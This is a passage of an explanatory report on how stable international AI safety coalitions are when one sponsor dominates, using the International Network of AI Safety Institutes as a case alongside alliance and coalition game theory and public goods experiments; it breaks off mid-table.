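# How stable AI safety coalitions are when they depend on one dominant sponsor

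## What a sponsor-led AI safety coalition is and how its stability is judged

An AI safety coalition is a group of governments, companies or research bodies that work together on the risks of advanced AI, for instance by testing models jointly or agreeing on how to test them. Many such groups depend on a single participant for most of what they need. One coalition, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), links government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The United States hosted the Network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, and took the chair, according to the launch fact sheet from NIST (2024), the American standards agency. By December 2025 the Network had a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and a British coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement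 and evaluations driven forward*, a UK government press release from that month, lists the same ten members that founded the Network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

No member left the Network over those thirteen months, but its name no longer included the word "safety", and the country that first convened the group no longer led it. Whether the Network held together depends on which of these changes one looks at, so judging the stability of a coalition like this requires separate terms for changes in membership, name and leadership.

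### The parties and their hold on each other

The *sponsor* is the one government or company that supplies most of a coalition's money, technical access or political weight. The United States at the 2024 launch is the obvious example, although the funding, discussed later, makes it a weaker fit than its role as chair suggests. Every other participant, whether a state, a company or an institute, is a *member*.

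*Leverage* is the sponsor's ability to change what members do by giving, withholding or threatening to withdraw what it supplies. A company that lets an institute test a model before release has leverage over that institute if it can refuse next time, even if it never threatens to. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London policy institute Chatham House, observes that "middle powers" (influential countries that are not at the AI frontier) worry about their future access to the technology, and that this worry has already made them less keen on strict governance.

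A sponsor's leverage depends largely on each party's *outside option*, which is what that party would get if it left or if no coalition existed. In June 2026 South Korea's institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI to work on a framework for evaluating AI security and to exchange technical information on testing in the Korean language and social setting. *South Korea Joins OpenAI's AI Security Alliance as 4th Nation* (IANS, 2026) lists the United States, Britain and Japan as the three countries that joined earlier. All four belong to the Network, and an institute that works directly with a developer loses less if the Network lapses. The other six members have less to fall back on, at least with OpenAI. Sponsors also have outside options, usually better ones. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it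 has little reason to bind them through an international agreement.

The kind of benefit a coalition produces also matters. A *public good* is a benefit that non-contributors enjoy too. For example, an evaluator in Brazil, which is not a member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, can still use the network's guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A *club good* is a benefit that members can keep from outsiders, such as access to chips or to an unreleased model. Club goods give a sponsor more leverage, because it cannot take back a published guide but can withhold next year's models. However, when a coalition produces only public goods, nobody has much reason to pay for them.

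*Cohesion*, finally, is how far members keep acting on the coalition's stated safety purpose, rather than just remaining members. Joint tests are among the most direct signs of it. Japan AISI's notice *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました* announced reports on a second and a third joint testing exercise, covering methods for testing models in many languages and for testing AI agents. It gave the number of participating countries as ten.

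### Money, technical inputs and political cover

A sponsor can supply three different things, and a coalition that loses its sponsor faces a different problem with each.

Money is the easiest of a sponsor's contributions to replace, because any donor's money will do and several donors can split a gap. The pledges at the Network's launch suggest that a sponsor may matter little for funding. NIST listed more than $11 million in pledges from governments and foundations for research on synthetic content (AI-generated images, sound and text). The United States designated $3.8 million through its aid agency, USAID, for AI work in partner countries that included synthetic content among other things. South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia about $1.4 million a year. The rest came from private funders: $3 million from the Knight Foundation, $1 million from the AI Safety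 Fund (which leading developers and philanthropies finance together) and $250,000 from the Omidyar Network. Counting one year of the annual pledges, USAID's share was about a third of the total. Over four years, South Korea's $7.2 million is nearly twice the USAID sum. On money alone, the Network hardly had a sponsor, though these pledges covered one research agenda and not the running costs of ten institutes. A group with a single funder would have a harder time replacing it, because each possible successor would prefer that someone else paid.

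Technical inputs are the models to be tested, the chips to run them on, and skilled evaluators. These often cannot be replaced at all. If a company withdraws access to its unreleased model, for example, no other donor can supply it. Chatham House's researchers find that regulators mostly lack the computing resources to evaluate frontier models independently, and so rely on developers' reports about themselves or on voluntary access agreements. They add that the £100 million Britain committed to its institute in 2023, for two years, is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. That comparison looks safe, because *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts OpenAI's computing commitment for 2026 at roughly $50 billion, or close to $1 billion a week for one company.

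Some technical inputs are easier to get. The Network ran its first joint test on Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) Meta had published, so any institute with enough hardware could run it without special access. Members can also develop their own evaluators. American, British and Singaporean experts led that first test together, so more than one member already had the skill, and in October 2026 the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their own two-day technical workshop with thirty participants (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*). But neither hardware nor skilled evaluators give an institute access to a model that its developer has not released.

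Political cover is backing that makes it safe or worthwhile for others to take part. A developer may open its models to foreign testers because its own government favours the arrangement, and a small state may join because a large ally has. Cover is hard to replace because it depends on who the sponsor is. In some matters the sponsor is a *veto player*, meaning that nothing can be done without its agreement or participation. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) give the example of limits on military AI, where they see no prospect of a broader consensus unless the United States and China agree first.

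The same authors are otherwise optimistic about doing without a centre. They argue for a "network of networks" in AI governance, with many hubs and some duplication of effort, so that a setback at one point does not stop the rest. This seems right for work that several hubs can do, such as writing test methods, but it helps little where the missing party is a veto player. Britain can convene the Network and edit its guidance, but it cannot speak for the United States, which has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers. American influence also continued after Britain became coordinator. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, hosted the San Diego meeting that confirmed the change, and NIST (2026) wrote that it would go on advocating for American interests in the Network's discussions.

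### Why AI coalitions come out lopsided

Few fields of international cooperation depend on so few countries and companies for their essential inputs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France and Canada. Among the Network's members, the United States made 50 and the next four together made 8. China, the second-largest producer, is not a member. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models that year, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42. The list is hand-picked and not a census, but the gap between the United States and the other members is too wide for the choice of models to explain.

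Computing power, or compute, is just as concentrated, whether one asks where it is, who owns it or who uses it. On location, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an estimate from customs records: since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. On ownership, Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about a quarter of the total to Google alone and just over 5% to all Chinese companies. (That 5% leaves out smuggled chips and measures ownership, so it does not contradict the 10% for location.)

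Chip use is the measure closest to safety testing, because the users are the companies that train the models. Epoch AI counts it in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its central estimates for December 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The margins of error are wide, so OpenAI's lead over DeepMind may not be real. All five companies are American or have American parents.

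A coalition that wants to test the strongest models therefore has to include a handful of American companies, or at least maintain working relations with them and the US government. Without their cooperation, it would have no frontier models to test, however many other members it had.

These percentages do not directly measure leverage. The American government does not own the chips on its soil, so it has leverage over them only as far as it can and will regulate their owners. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a government that currently prefers to shield its industry from regulation. The companies also depend on others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud providers, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes. A coalition can therefore depend on one sponsor for political support and another for technical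 access, and the two may want different things.

### Collapse, hollowing and capture

Sponsor-led coalitions can fail in three ways. In a *collapse*, the coalition dissolves or stops joint work. In *hollowing*, the membership stays the same while the mandate, budget or output shrinks. In *capture*, the coalition survives but serves the sponsor's interests instead of its stated purpose. An outsider can look for each failure by checking who belongs, what resources the group has, what its mandate is, and what its members produce together.

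| | Membership | Resources | Mandate | Joint output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Members leave, or the group dissolves | Dry up | Lapses | Stops |
| Hollowing | Unchanged | May shrink | May narrow or turn vague | May become thin or rare |
| Capture | Often unchanged | Steady, or even growing | Bends towards the sponsor's interests | Continues, on subjects that suit the sponsor |

A count of members covers only the first row. Governments seldom gain anything by formally quitting a voluntary group that asks little of them, so the membership list can stay complete long after the work has stopped. The count also weights all members equally, although losing one that supplies no models, money or staff changes much less than losing the sponsor. It can even move in the wrong direction, because a group may grow after lowering its demands or do better work after an obstructive member leaves.

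The Network shows that a coalition's mandate can change while its membership and joint output continue. It still had ten members in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, and its latest joint publication was that month's best-practice guide. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) presented the group as a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety, but the British press release of December 2025 describes its purpose as measuring and evaluating what advanced AI can do. Changes in resources are harder to judge because the launch pledges were for a single research agenda.

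There are arguments both for and against calling this hollowing. The British government says the new focus reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and a narrow technical mandate may be what kept all ten members in the group. But the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which covers the San Diego meeting, lists as an open question whether evaluations should rest on "risk models", meaning accounts of how the thing measured could lead to harm in the world. That is a large question to leave open for a group that began with safety as its purpose. It is also a real methodological dispute, though, and isn't enough evidence to decide whether the group has been hollowed out.

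Capture is even harder to establish. A captured coalition and a cohesive one behave the same way as long as the sponsor wants what the charter calls for, so observers can tell them apart only when the sponsor's interests conflict with the coalition's stated purpose. An American promise to advocate for American interests doesn't show capture by itself, since every member would be expected to do the same for its own interests.

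### What evidence there is

Economists and political scientists use formal models to work out when a coalition is *self-enforcing*, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The reasoning is exact, but the answer depends on the payoffs that the modeller assumes. Experiments that put people or AI agents into small versions of the same problem make cause and effect clear, though the stakes are far lower than those a government faces. Statistics on international organisations cover decades of departures and closures, nearly all of them in fields other than AI. Histories of a particular sponsor's retreat supply detail that the statistics lack, but a historian may have picked the case to fit a conclusion. Proposed charters show which safeguards people think would work, although few have yet been tested by a sponsor that wanted to break them.

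The direct record on AI begins in 2023 and covers only a handful of coalitions, and the Network itself was just two years old in November 2026. The cases are also not independent, because the United States or an American company sponsors most of them. This makes it hard to separate the effects of having a dominant sponsor from the effects of American politics in those years. Some of the most interesting claims are too recent to have been tested. Chatham House's researchers describe Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on supply chains, as a coalition that rests openly on shared interests, and they cite the AI scholar Anton Leicht for the view that such a bargain may eventually prove a stronger basis than shared values. They call the transition uncertain.

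## Formal models of who joins, who stays and what the sponsor can take

A coalition based on interests lasts only while each party does better inside it than outside. Economists and political scientists have modelled that condition since the 1960s, mostly for military alliances, trade rules and environmental treaties. In some models the members benefit at the sponsor's expense, while in others the sponsor can take almost everything the coalition produces. Most of the difference comes from whether the sponsor can exclude others from the benefit.

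### Why one party pays more than its share

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people with a common interest often do nothing about it. In a large group, each contributor bears the full burden of its contribution but gets only a small part of the benefit, so each prefers to wait for the others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recalls that this argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Olson made an exception for what he called a *privileged group*, in which at least one member values the good enough to provide it alone. A sponsor-led coalition that produces public goods is a privileged group as long as the sponsor values those goods that much.

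*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) models an alliance between two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, with the same enemy and the same cost of defence. Each buys defence until one more unit would be worth less to it than it costs. Big Atlantis values defence more, so on its own it would buy more than Little Atlantis would. Once they form an alliance, each benefits from what the other buys. Big Atlantis already buys more than Little Atlantis wants, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. The result is less extreme if Little Atlantis spends part of what it saves on more defence, but Big Atlantis still pays a larger share of the costs than it gets of the benefits.

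The alliance also ends up with too little defence, because no country counts the benefit to the others when it decides how much to buy. If one more unit of defence is worth vᵢ to country i and costs c, each contributing country stops buying where vᵢ = c. The countries as a group would gain if they kept buying until v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ = c.

NATO figures from the mid-1960s roughly fitted the theory. Across fourteen members, larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The sample is small, though, and Portugal, one of the smallest economies, spent 7.7%. NATO's shared depots and pipelines provide a more telling comparison, since members had agreed on the percentage that each would pay of every addition. The correlation reversed for these costs, to −0.54. The United States accounted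 for about three-quarters of the members' combined military budgets in 1960 but only 37% of the infrastructure costs. Some of the reversal probably has another cause, since the depots were in continental Europe and brought business to nearby countries.

Olson and Zeckhauser thought that small allies usually have the advantage when they bargain with a large one. The large country loses more by withholding its contribution, because it values the result more, and even if it won everything it bargained for, it would gain only a small contribution from the small country.

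Members contribute more when the work also benefits them individually. Portugal enlarged its army to fight the independence movement in Angola, which also strengthened NATO somewhat. Sandler's (1993) survey of later research, *The Economic Theory of Alliances*, calls this the joint product model. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that some mistrust among allies can enlarge their combined forces, because each has private reasons to arm. In AI testing, private benefits could come from meeting local needs. South Korea's institute, whose agreement with OpenAI covers testing in Korean, would presumably want such tests even if no sponsor paid for them.

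### When the sponsor works, pays or stops

Suppose a coalition produces safety research that anyone can use. A unit of research costs 1. The sponsor has the staff and computers to do 6 units, and each of four members can do 1, so together they can produce at most 10. Each unit is worth 0.3 to every member and *s* to the sponsor, no matter who produces it. Only the sponsor has money to pay others.

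No member will do a unit of work unpaid, because it would spend 1 to get 0.3. It will do the work if someone pays it the missing 0.7. The sponsor will therefore do units itself if *s* is at least 1, and pay members to do them if *s* is at least 0.7.

| Value of a unit to the sponsor (*s*) | What the sponsor does | Output | Sponsor's net gain | Each member's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Works and pays members | 10 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
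| 0.8 | Only pays members | 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Output stays the same as *s* falls from 1.5 to 1, then drops by the sponsor's six units all at once. The other four units disappear when *s* drops below 0.7. Watching the coalition's output alone would give no warning of either drop. The collapse is also wasteful, because at *s* = 0.6 a unit is still worth 0.6 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.8 to the five parties together, nearly twice its cost.

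Just before the end, at *s* = 0.8, the members receive nine-tenths of the total gain. This is a small-scale version of Olson and Zeckhauser's lopsided alliance. The sponsor has so little at stake that a modest change of interest is enough to make it stop sponsoring.

A cost-sharing rule like the one for NATO's pipelines would keep the work going if members could pay. If the parties split the cost of every unit in proportion to its value to them, then at *s* = 0.6 the sponsor pays a third and each member a sixth. Each party then pays less per unit than it gains, so all ten units are worth doing. If each unit also brought its producer a private benefit of 0.5, the shortfall would drop to 0.2 and the sponsor would keep paying.

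Members may also be able to continue without the sponsor if they can bind one another, so that either all of them work or none does. Four members would each spend 1 and get back 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, but three would each get back only 0.9 and would stop working. The coalition of four can therefore survive the sponsor's departure, but not if one member leaves as well.

That calculation assumes that the research is equally useful without the sponsor. If the members lose access to the sponsor's models, they may learn less from their tests, and the value of a unit to each member might fall to 0.2. Four members would then get back 0.8 each and fail too. It would take six members to come out ahead.

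Members who can continue alone are safer if the sponsor leaves, but their ability to do so also gives the sponsor a reason to leave. At *s* = 0.8, the sponsor nets 0.4 by paying the members. If it knew that they would do the same four units of research without payment, it could stop paying and get research worth 3.2 for free.

### Whether a coalition needs a leader

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger thought that some kinds of order depend on a single leader. In *The World in Depression* (1973) he argued that the interwar slump was so deep because no country was able and willing to steady the world economy. According to a summary from the Independent Institute, an American research organisation, the leader had to keep its market open to goods that nobody else would buy, lend long-term when others cut back, and act as lender of last resort. Scholars built this claim into *hegemonic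 stability theory*, which ties international cooperation to the presence of a hegemon, a state far stronger than the rest. A retrospective from RIETI, a Japanese research institute, shifts the emphasis slightly, to interwar Europe's lack of both a government or central bank able to lead and a public authority for the whole continent. On that reading, a common institution might have done the job of a leading state.

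In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) separated a benevolent version of the theory from a coercive one. Roughly, the leader pays for everyone in the benevolent version and makes the others pay in the coercive one. Both versions require the benefits to be public goods and assume that the other states cannot act together. Snidal doubted the second assumption. He argued that if a small group can organise itself, a leader's decline may leave the group better off, with the benefits shared more fairly.

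The numbers above can produce this result if there are no side payments and one fewer member, leaving the sponsor and three others. At *s* = 1.1 the sponsor does its six units whatever happens, because each returns more than the sponsor puts in. If the three members agreed to add their own units, each would get back only 0.9 for the 1 it put in, so they do nothing. The four parties' net gains total 6.0, of which the sponsor gets 0.6. If *s* falls to 0.9, the sponsor will no longer work alone, and without its work the members would get nothing. All four then gain from a pact under which everyone works or nobody does. Output rises to nine units and total net gains to 7.2. The sponsor's net gain rises to 2.1, while each member's falls only from 1.8 to 1.7. The sponsor could not have obtained this pact at *s* = 1.1, because nobody would have believed its threat to stop.

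But if one member quits the pact, the remaining three would do better to continue than to stop, and the quitter would get eight units for free. The pact therefore holds only if every member believes the others would stop if it quit. Several writers have found difficulties in the step from one leader to a small group. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal's conclusion but considered his defence of it ill-founded, and offered a different model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that a small group that could profitably supply a good for everyone still faces a free-rider problem of its own, and that resentment of the many outsiders who contribute nothing can make it worse. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues that great powers can jointly replace a leader,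 but only with an institution that shapes their behaviour.

*Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) examines when a threat to stop contributing is believable. In its model, an indefinitely repeated game, the leader chooses which states should contribute and how much effort each must make. If a state shirks, everyone stops contributing for a set number of rounds. With a pure public good no milder penalty exists, and stopping also hurts the leader.

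Two conditions then limit what the leader can ask. Each member must be large enough to benefit noticeably from its own contribution, or it will shirk. The leader must prefer a temporary halt to carrying on without the shirker. Demanding more effort makes the members' condition harder to meet, so the smallest states drop out first. But it makes the leader's threat of a halt more believable, because a halt also spares the leader a burdensome effort. In one of the worlds that Stone and colleagues computed, the leader's best demand rose from 2.88 to 12.34 when it brought in larger states, but later fell from 14.98 to 13.89 when it brought in the last tiny one.

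Simulations by Stone and colleagues suggest that a very strong leader tends to form a narrow coalition that requires a lot of its members, while a weaker leader forms a broad one that requires little. Participation generally rises as the leader declines, so if AI coalitions behave similarly, new members might well join after a sponsor weakens. However, the result assumes that every contributor makes the same effort. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that the leader could bring every country in by setting a separate quota for each. The assumption of equal effort may not suit AI coalitions well, because their members already contribute very different things.

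The historical evidence for leadership theory is mixed. Stone and colleagues regard the theory as largely discredited. *Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) cites research by Broner and co-authors in which hegemons were associated with more trade agreements, and more effective ones, over 180 years. That would be compatible with Snidal's view, since leaders may help cooperation without being necessary to it.

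### Self-enforcing coalitions and side payments

When every state is free to leave, how many will stay? Claude d'Aspremont and three co-authors set out the standard test in 1983, in a study of firms that collude on prices. Let M(k) be what each member gets in a coalition of k members, and N(k) what an outsider gets when k others belong. The coalition is self-enforcing if it meets two conditions:

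- Internal stability: M(k) ≥ N(k − 1). A member does at least as well by staying as it would by leaving the other k − 1 to carry on or give up.
- External stability: N(k) ≥ M(k + 1). An outsider does at least as well by staying out as it would by becoming member number k + 1.

Scott Barrett applied the test to environmental treaties in 1994 and found that a self-enforcing treaty could attract many countries only when cooperating gained them little more than acting separately.

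The earlier example without a sponsor shows why. Twenty identical states can each do one unit of work at a cost of 1, and each unit is worth 0.3 to every state. A coalition of four gives each member a net gain of 0.2. If one leaves, the other three stop and the leaver gets nothing, so all four stay. A fifth state gets 1.2 from the coalition's work if it stays out, but would get only 5 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.5 if it joined, so it and the other fifteen stay out. If all twenty worked, each would gain 5.

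Members cannot solve this by moving money among themselves. A coalition of five has 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 to divide, but each member could get 1.2 by leaving, for a total of 6. An outsider would have to add 3.5 to hold the five together, and would get only one more unit than the four produce anyway. In general, payments among members can hold a coalition together only if its total gain is at least the sum of what each member would get by leaving alone.

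Side payments work better when the parties differ. A sponsor that values a unit at 1.5 and buys it for 0.7 leaves both sides no worse off, and usually better off. But the payment does not change the member's underlying interests, so the sponsor must keep paying to keep the member working.

*The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the *cost of stability* as the smallest outside payment, conditional on nobody leaving, that makes it worthwhile for everyone to stay. Suppose any two of three parties can do a job worth 1. However the three divide the 1, some pair gets less than it could make by dropping the third. An outside payment of 0.5 solves the problem, because each party can then have 0.5 and no pair can do better. When groups never lose value by merging, the cost of stability for n parties is at most √n − 1 times the value of what they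 produce together, or about 2.2 times for ten parties. Holding a coalition together can therefore cost more than the coalition is worth, although an outside funder with its own reasons might still pay.

### What an indispensable sponsor can take

Members lose their advantage over the sponsor when it can exclude them from what it provides, such as access to its unreleased models. In *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, Gowa lists the public-goods premise among the parts of hegemonic theory that critics attacked. Stone and colleagues cite her view that much international cooperation looks more like a private good.

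Game theorists study this kind of bargaining with the *core*, the set of ways to divide a coalition's total value so that no party or subgroup could do better by leaving and working on its own. If v(G) is the value a group G can produce by itself, a division is in the core when all the shares add up to the full coalition's value and the shares of every group G total at least v(G).

Let S be a sponsor and A and B two members. S and either member can produce 60, and all three can produce 100. Without S nobody can produce anything, and S alone produces nothing either:

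v(S,A) = v(S,B) = 60, v(S,A,B) = 100, v(A,B) = 0

Since S and A can make 60 without B, B can claim at most the remaining 40. The same limit applies to A, so S gets at least 20. A and B can make nothing without S, so their shares can fall to zero. S can therefore take anything from 20 to 100.

The link between dependence and stability is even stronger when a group either succeeds completely or fails. Bachrach and colleagues restate a well-known theorem that the core of such a game is empty if no party is a veto player, so every division of the gain gives some group a reason to leave. If there are veto players, the core is not empty, but every division in it gives them the entire gain.

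Now suppose that A and B become able to make 50 together without S. Their joint share must then be at least 50, so the most S can take falls from 100 to 50. This limit holds even if A and B keep working with S, which would still produce more.

A division of rewards can be stable but unfair. Bachrach, Porat and Rosenschein (2014), in *Sharing Rewards in Cooperative Connectivity Games*, contrast the core, which concerns stability, with the Shapley value, a common standard of fairness. A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the parties could join. S adds nothing if it joins first, 60 if second and 100 if last, for an average of 53.3. A and B get 23.3 each. If S takes all 100, it gets almost twice its fair share by this standard, but the division is still in the core because neither A nor B has a better alternative.

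Giving S all 100 is only just stable, though, because A and B would lose nothing by leaving, and the smallest rival offer would draw them away. In *Least cores in energy community games*, Bigi, Fioriti and colleagues (2025) studied households and firms that share electricity through a manager they cannot bypass. They looked for the *least core*, the divisions that maximise the smallest loss any party or subgroup would suffer by leaving. For S, A and B that division is 60, 20 and 20, and any party or pair would lose at least 20 by leaving.

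| | A and B alone can make 0 | A and B alone can make 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of S's share in the core | 20 to 100 | 20 to 50 |
| S's Shapley value | 53.3 | 36.7 |
| S's share in the least core | 60 | 40 |
| Least that any party or pair loses by leaving (least core) | 20 | 10 |

An outside option gives the members a fairer deal but halves the safety margin. If the two members could make more than 80 together without the sponsor, the core would be empty. At 90, the three pairs could make 60, 60 and 90, so the coalition would need 105 to satisfy them all, but it has only 100. Bigi and colleagues show that fixed admission fees can also leave the core empty, even though the manager is indispensable.

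The core leaves out the members' power to bargain as a bloc. S cannot produce anything alone, so A and B could agree to refuse together. If the bloc and S then split the gain equally, each side would get 50, even though A and B had built nothing of their own. How much this would help a group of AI institutes depends on how much the sponsor needs them. A developer that can sell its model without outside testing has a much better alternative than S does.

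### Joining because the old situation has gone

All of these tests compare membership with what a party could get by leaving now. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that this comparison can mislead. Some states have what he called *go-it-alone power*, which means they can proceed without the others and thereby remove the status quo as an option. The others then join because staying out has become worse, although they would have preferred that the new arrangement had never existed. Gruber interpreted Mexico's entry into the North American Free Trade Agreement this way, because the United States and Canada already had a trade agreement.

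For example, a state gets a payoff of 40 while no coalition exists. Once a sponsor and its partners form one, outsiders get 10 and members get 25, so the state joins and stays. Its membership passes the test of internal stability every year, even though the state is 15 worse off than before the coalition formed. Long membership therefore shows that a state would be worse off if it left, but not that it has gained from the coalition.

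Go-it-alone power can also increase the sponsor's share inside a coalition. If A and B could once make 50 together, but S's own system then displaces theirs, the most S can take rises from 50 back to 100. Something similar could happen with AI testing without any threat from the sponsor. A government might prefer that no foreign institute had privileged access to frontier models, but still seek such access once its rivals had it.

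### Why a sponsor might accept rules

A sponsor that takes all it can may leave nobody willing to depend on it. Carvalho and colleagues model this possibility in world trade, where the leading country decides in each period whether rules or bargaining power will govern trade. If the leader is a hegemon, smaller countries avoid power-based deals because they expect it to treat them harshly once they have committed themselves. The hegemon therefore prefers rules, which bring them in. A country that is dominant but not a hegemon can bargain hard and still find partners, so its short-run interest is to abandon rules.

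A leading country may still keep the rules if it expects to lose its lead. Rules are hard to rebuild, and a country that scraps them may later face a stronger rival without their protection. This works only if countries are patient and leadership changes hands often enough. Building rules must also be moderately hard. If it is very easy, leaders drop the rules and rebuild them in cycles, and if it is very hard, no leader builds them at all.

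In this model a hegemon is necessary to create the rules but not to maintain them, which contradicts the older claim that order ends with its leader. Rules are harder to sustain with two rival leaders than with several smaller ones, because each of the two can exploit its market power or leave the other to maintain the rules. Carvalho and colleagues also find that if a leader threatens the system, members can exclude it, which reduces the gains from trade, or offer it the smallest concession that keeps it in.

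The argument assumes that smaller countries can stay away, but go-it-alone power can take that option from them. If members lose more by refusing than by submitting, even an overwhelming leader has little need to reassure them. The sponsor's need to reassure members therefore depends largely on whether AI institutes and their governments can do useful work without its models. A dominant sponsor that expects its technical lead to last also has less reason to protect rules it would need only after losing that lead.

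### Known payoffs, fixed interests and enforceable payments

The worked examples assume that everyone knows what a unit of safety work is worth to everyone else. In practice, each party knows its own interests best and may gain by misstating them. A sponsor with *s* = 0.8 could claim that its value is 0.6, hoping the members will do the work unpaid. A member could claim a shortfall of 0.75 instead of 0.7, and the sponsor would still pay. If the member claimed 0.85, the sponsor would refuse, and a deal that both would have welcomed would fail. In AI safety, the parties themselves may also not know how much a given test reduces risk.

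The examples also hold each party's interests fixed while it decides. Carvalho and colleagues let the identity of the leader change, but in their model a country's preferences depend on its size, not on elections. A new government or a fiercer commercial race could lower *s* within months. If *s* starts at 0.8, a fall of slightly more than 0.1 is enough to stop all paid work. Members who foresee this may choose not to hire and train evaluators, so output can suffer while the sponsor is still paying.

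Finally, someone has to enforce the side payments. In a single exchange, a sponsor that pays after the work is done already has the research and can keep its 0.7, while a member paid in advance can keep the money and skip the work. Repetition can help, because a sponsor that cheats today loses the units it would have bought later. But it helps less when the sponsor values the research less. At *s* = 1.5 the sponsor gains 0.8 on every unit it buys, so losing one future unit outweighs the 0.7 it would save by cheating. At *s* = 0.8 it gains only 0.1 on each, so it has to care about more than seven future rounds before it gains by keeping its promise.

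## Experiments with people and simulations with AI agents

In the formal models, a party contributes only when it gains by doing so. Real people often contribute to a common cause at their own expense, give less when others hold back, and sometimes pay to punish those who give nothing. Experimenters can test how a sponsor affects this behavior by adding a sponsor-like player to some groups and not others.

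Most of these experiments use a *public goods game*. Each player gets some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. Giving a token benefits the group but leaves the giver worse off, as with the units of research in the earlier examples.

### Whether others give less when one player gives a lot

In *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, Reuben and Riedl (2008) created small versions of Olson's privileged group at the University of Amsterdam. Their 81 participants played in groups of three for ten rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. In ordinary groups, each member earned 0.5 for every token in the pot. In privileged groups, one member chosen at random earned 1.5 per token, and so maximized their own earnings by giving everything, whatever the others did.

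Ordinary groups contributed an average of 12.63 tokens a round out of a possible 60, and privileged groups 26.04. The strong contributor accounted for nearly all the difference. The other members of privileged groups gave 4.50 tokens each, about the same as the 4.21 that players gave in ordinary groups.

So having someone else give a lot did not make people give less. But they had little left to cut, since contributions in ordinary groups fell almost to zero by the last round. Little Atlantis also free-rode because it already had enough, and the Amsterdam game leaves that reason out, since the fiftieth token was worth as much as the first.

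The strong contributors gave 17.03 tokens on average, less than the 20 that would have earned them the most. They tended to give less after rounds in which the others had given little, which looks like retaliation, even though it reduced their own earnings. A sponsor might likewise cut its support out of irritation with the coalition's members, even while it still benefits from the work.

In a second set of groups, players saw what everyone had given and could then punish each other. Each token spent on punishment took three from the punished player. Contributions rose to 47.19 in ordinary groups but only to 37.08 in privileged ones. With six groups of each kind, that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.120). The evidence for a gap is stronger among players who got 0.5 per token. They gave 15.73 in ordinary groups and 9.32 in privileged ones (p = 0.033).

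Reuben and Riedl trace the weaker effect both to the members who punished and to those who were punished. Strong contributors paid little attention to how the other two members' contributions compared when deciding whom to punish. Members who had given nothing raised their contributions after being punished, but only about half as much as their counterparts in ordinary groups. In the early rounds, members also seemed to punish the strong contributor simply for being in a better position.

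The payoffs may explain why members resisted. When the strong contributor gives 20 tokens, the other two members earn 30 each whether they give nothing or all 20 of their own tokens, while the strong contributor's earnings rise from 30 to 90 if they give everything. In an ordinary group, going from no contributions to full contributions raises everyone's earnings from 20 to 30. The other members of privileged groups therefore had nothing to gain from cooperating fully with each other. The result probably applies best to coalitions in which the sponsor gets most of the benefit from the members' work. Pressure might work better where members also gain from one another's efforts.

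### Leaders who can exclude

A sponsor that supplies a club good can exclude a member as well as punish it at the sponsor's own expense. In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Güth, Levati and colleagues, 2006), one member of each group contributed before the others decided. Contributions rose, and they rose further when that leader could also exclude people.

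*The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments* (Rivas and Sutter, 2008) reused some of those data and added other kinds of leader. Altogether, 384 students in Jena played in groups of four for 24 rounds. Each had 25 tokens per round, and every token put in the pot paid 0.4 to each member. After each round, a leader with exclusion power could bar one member from the next round, who then kept their 25 tokens but got nothing from the pot.

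| Leader | Groups | Average contribution, rounds 1–16 | Groups voting for a leader, round 17 | Groups voting for a leader, round 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
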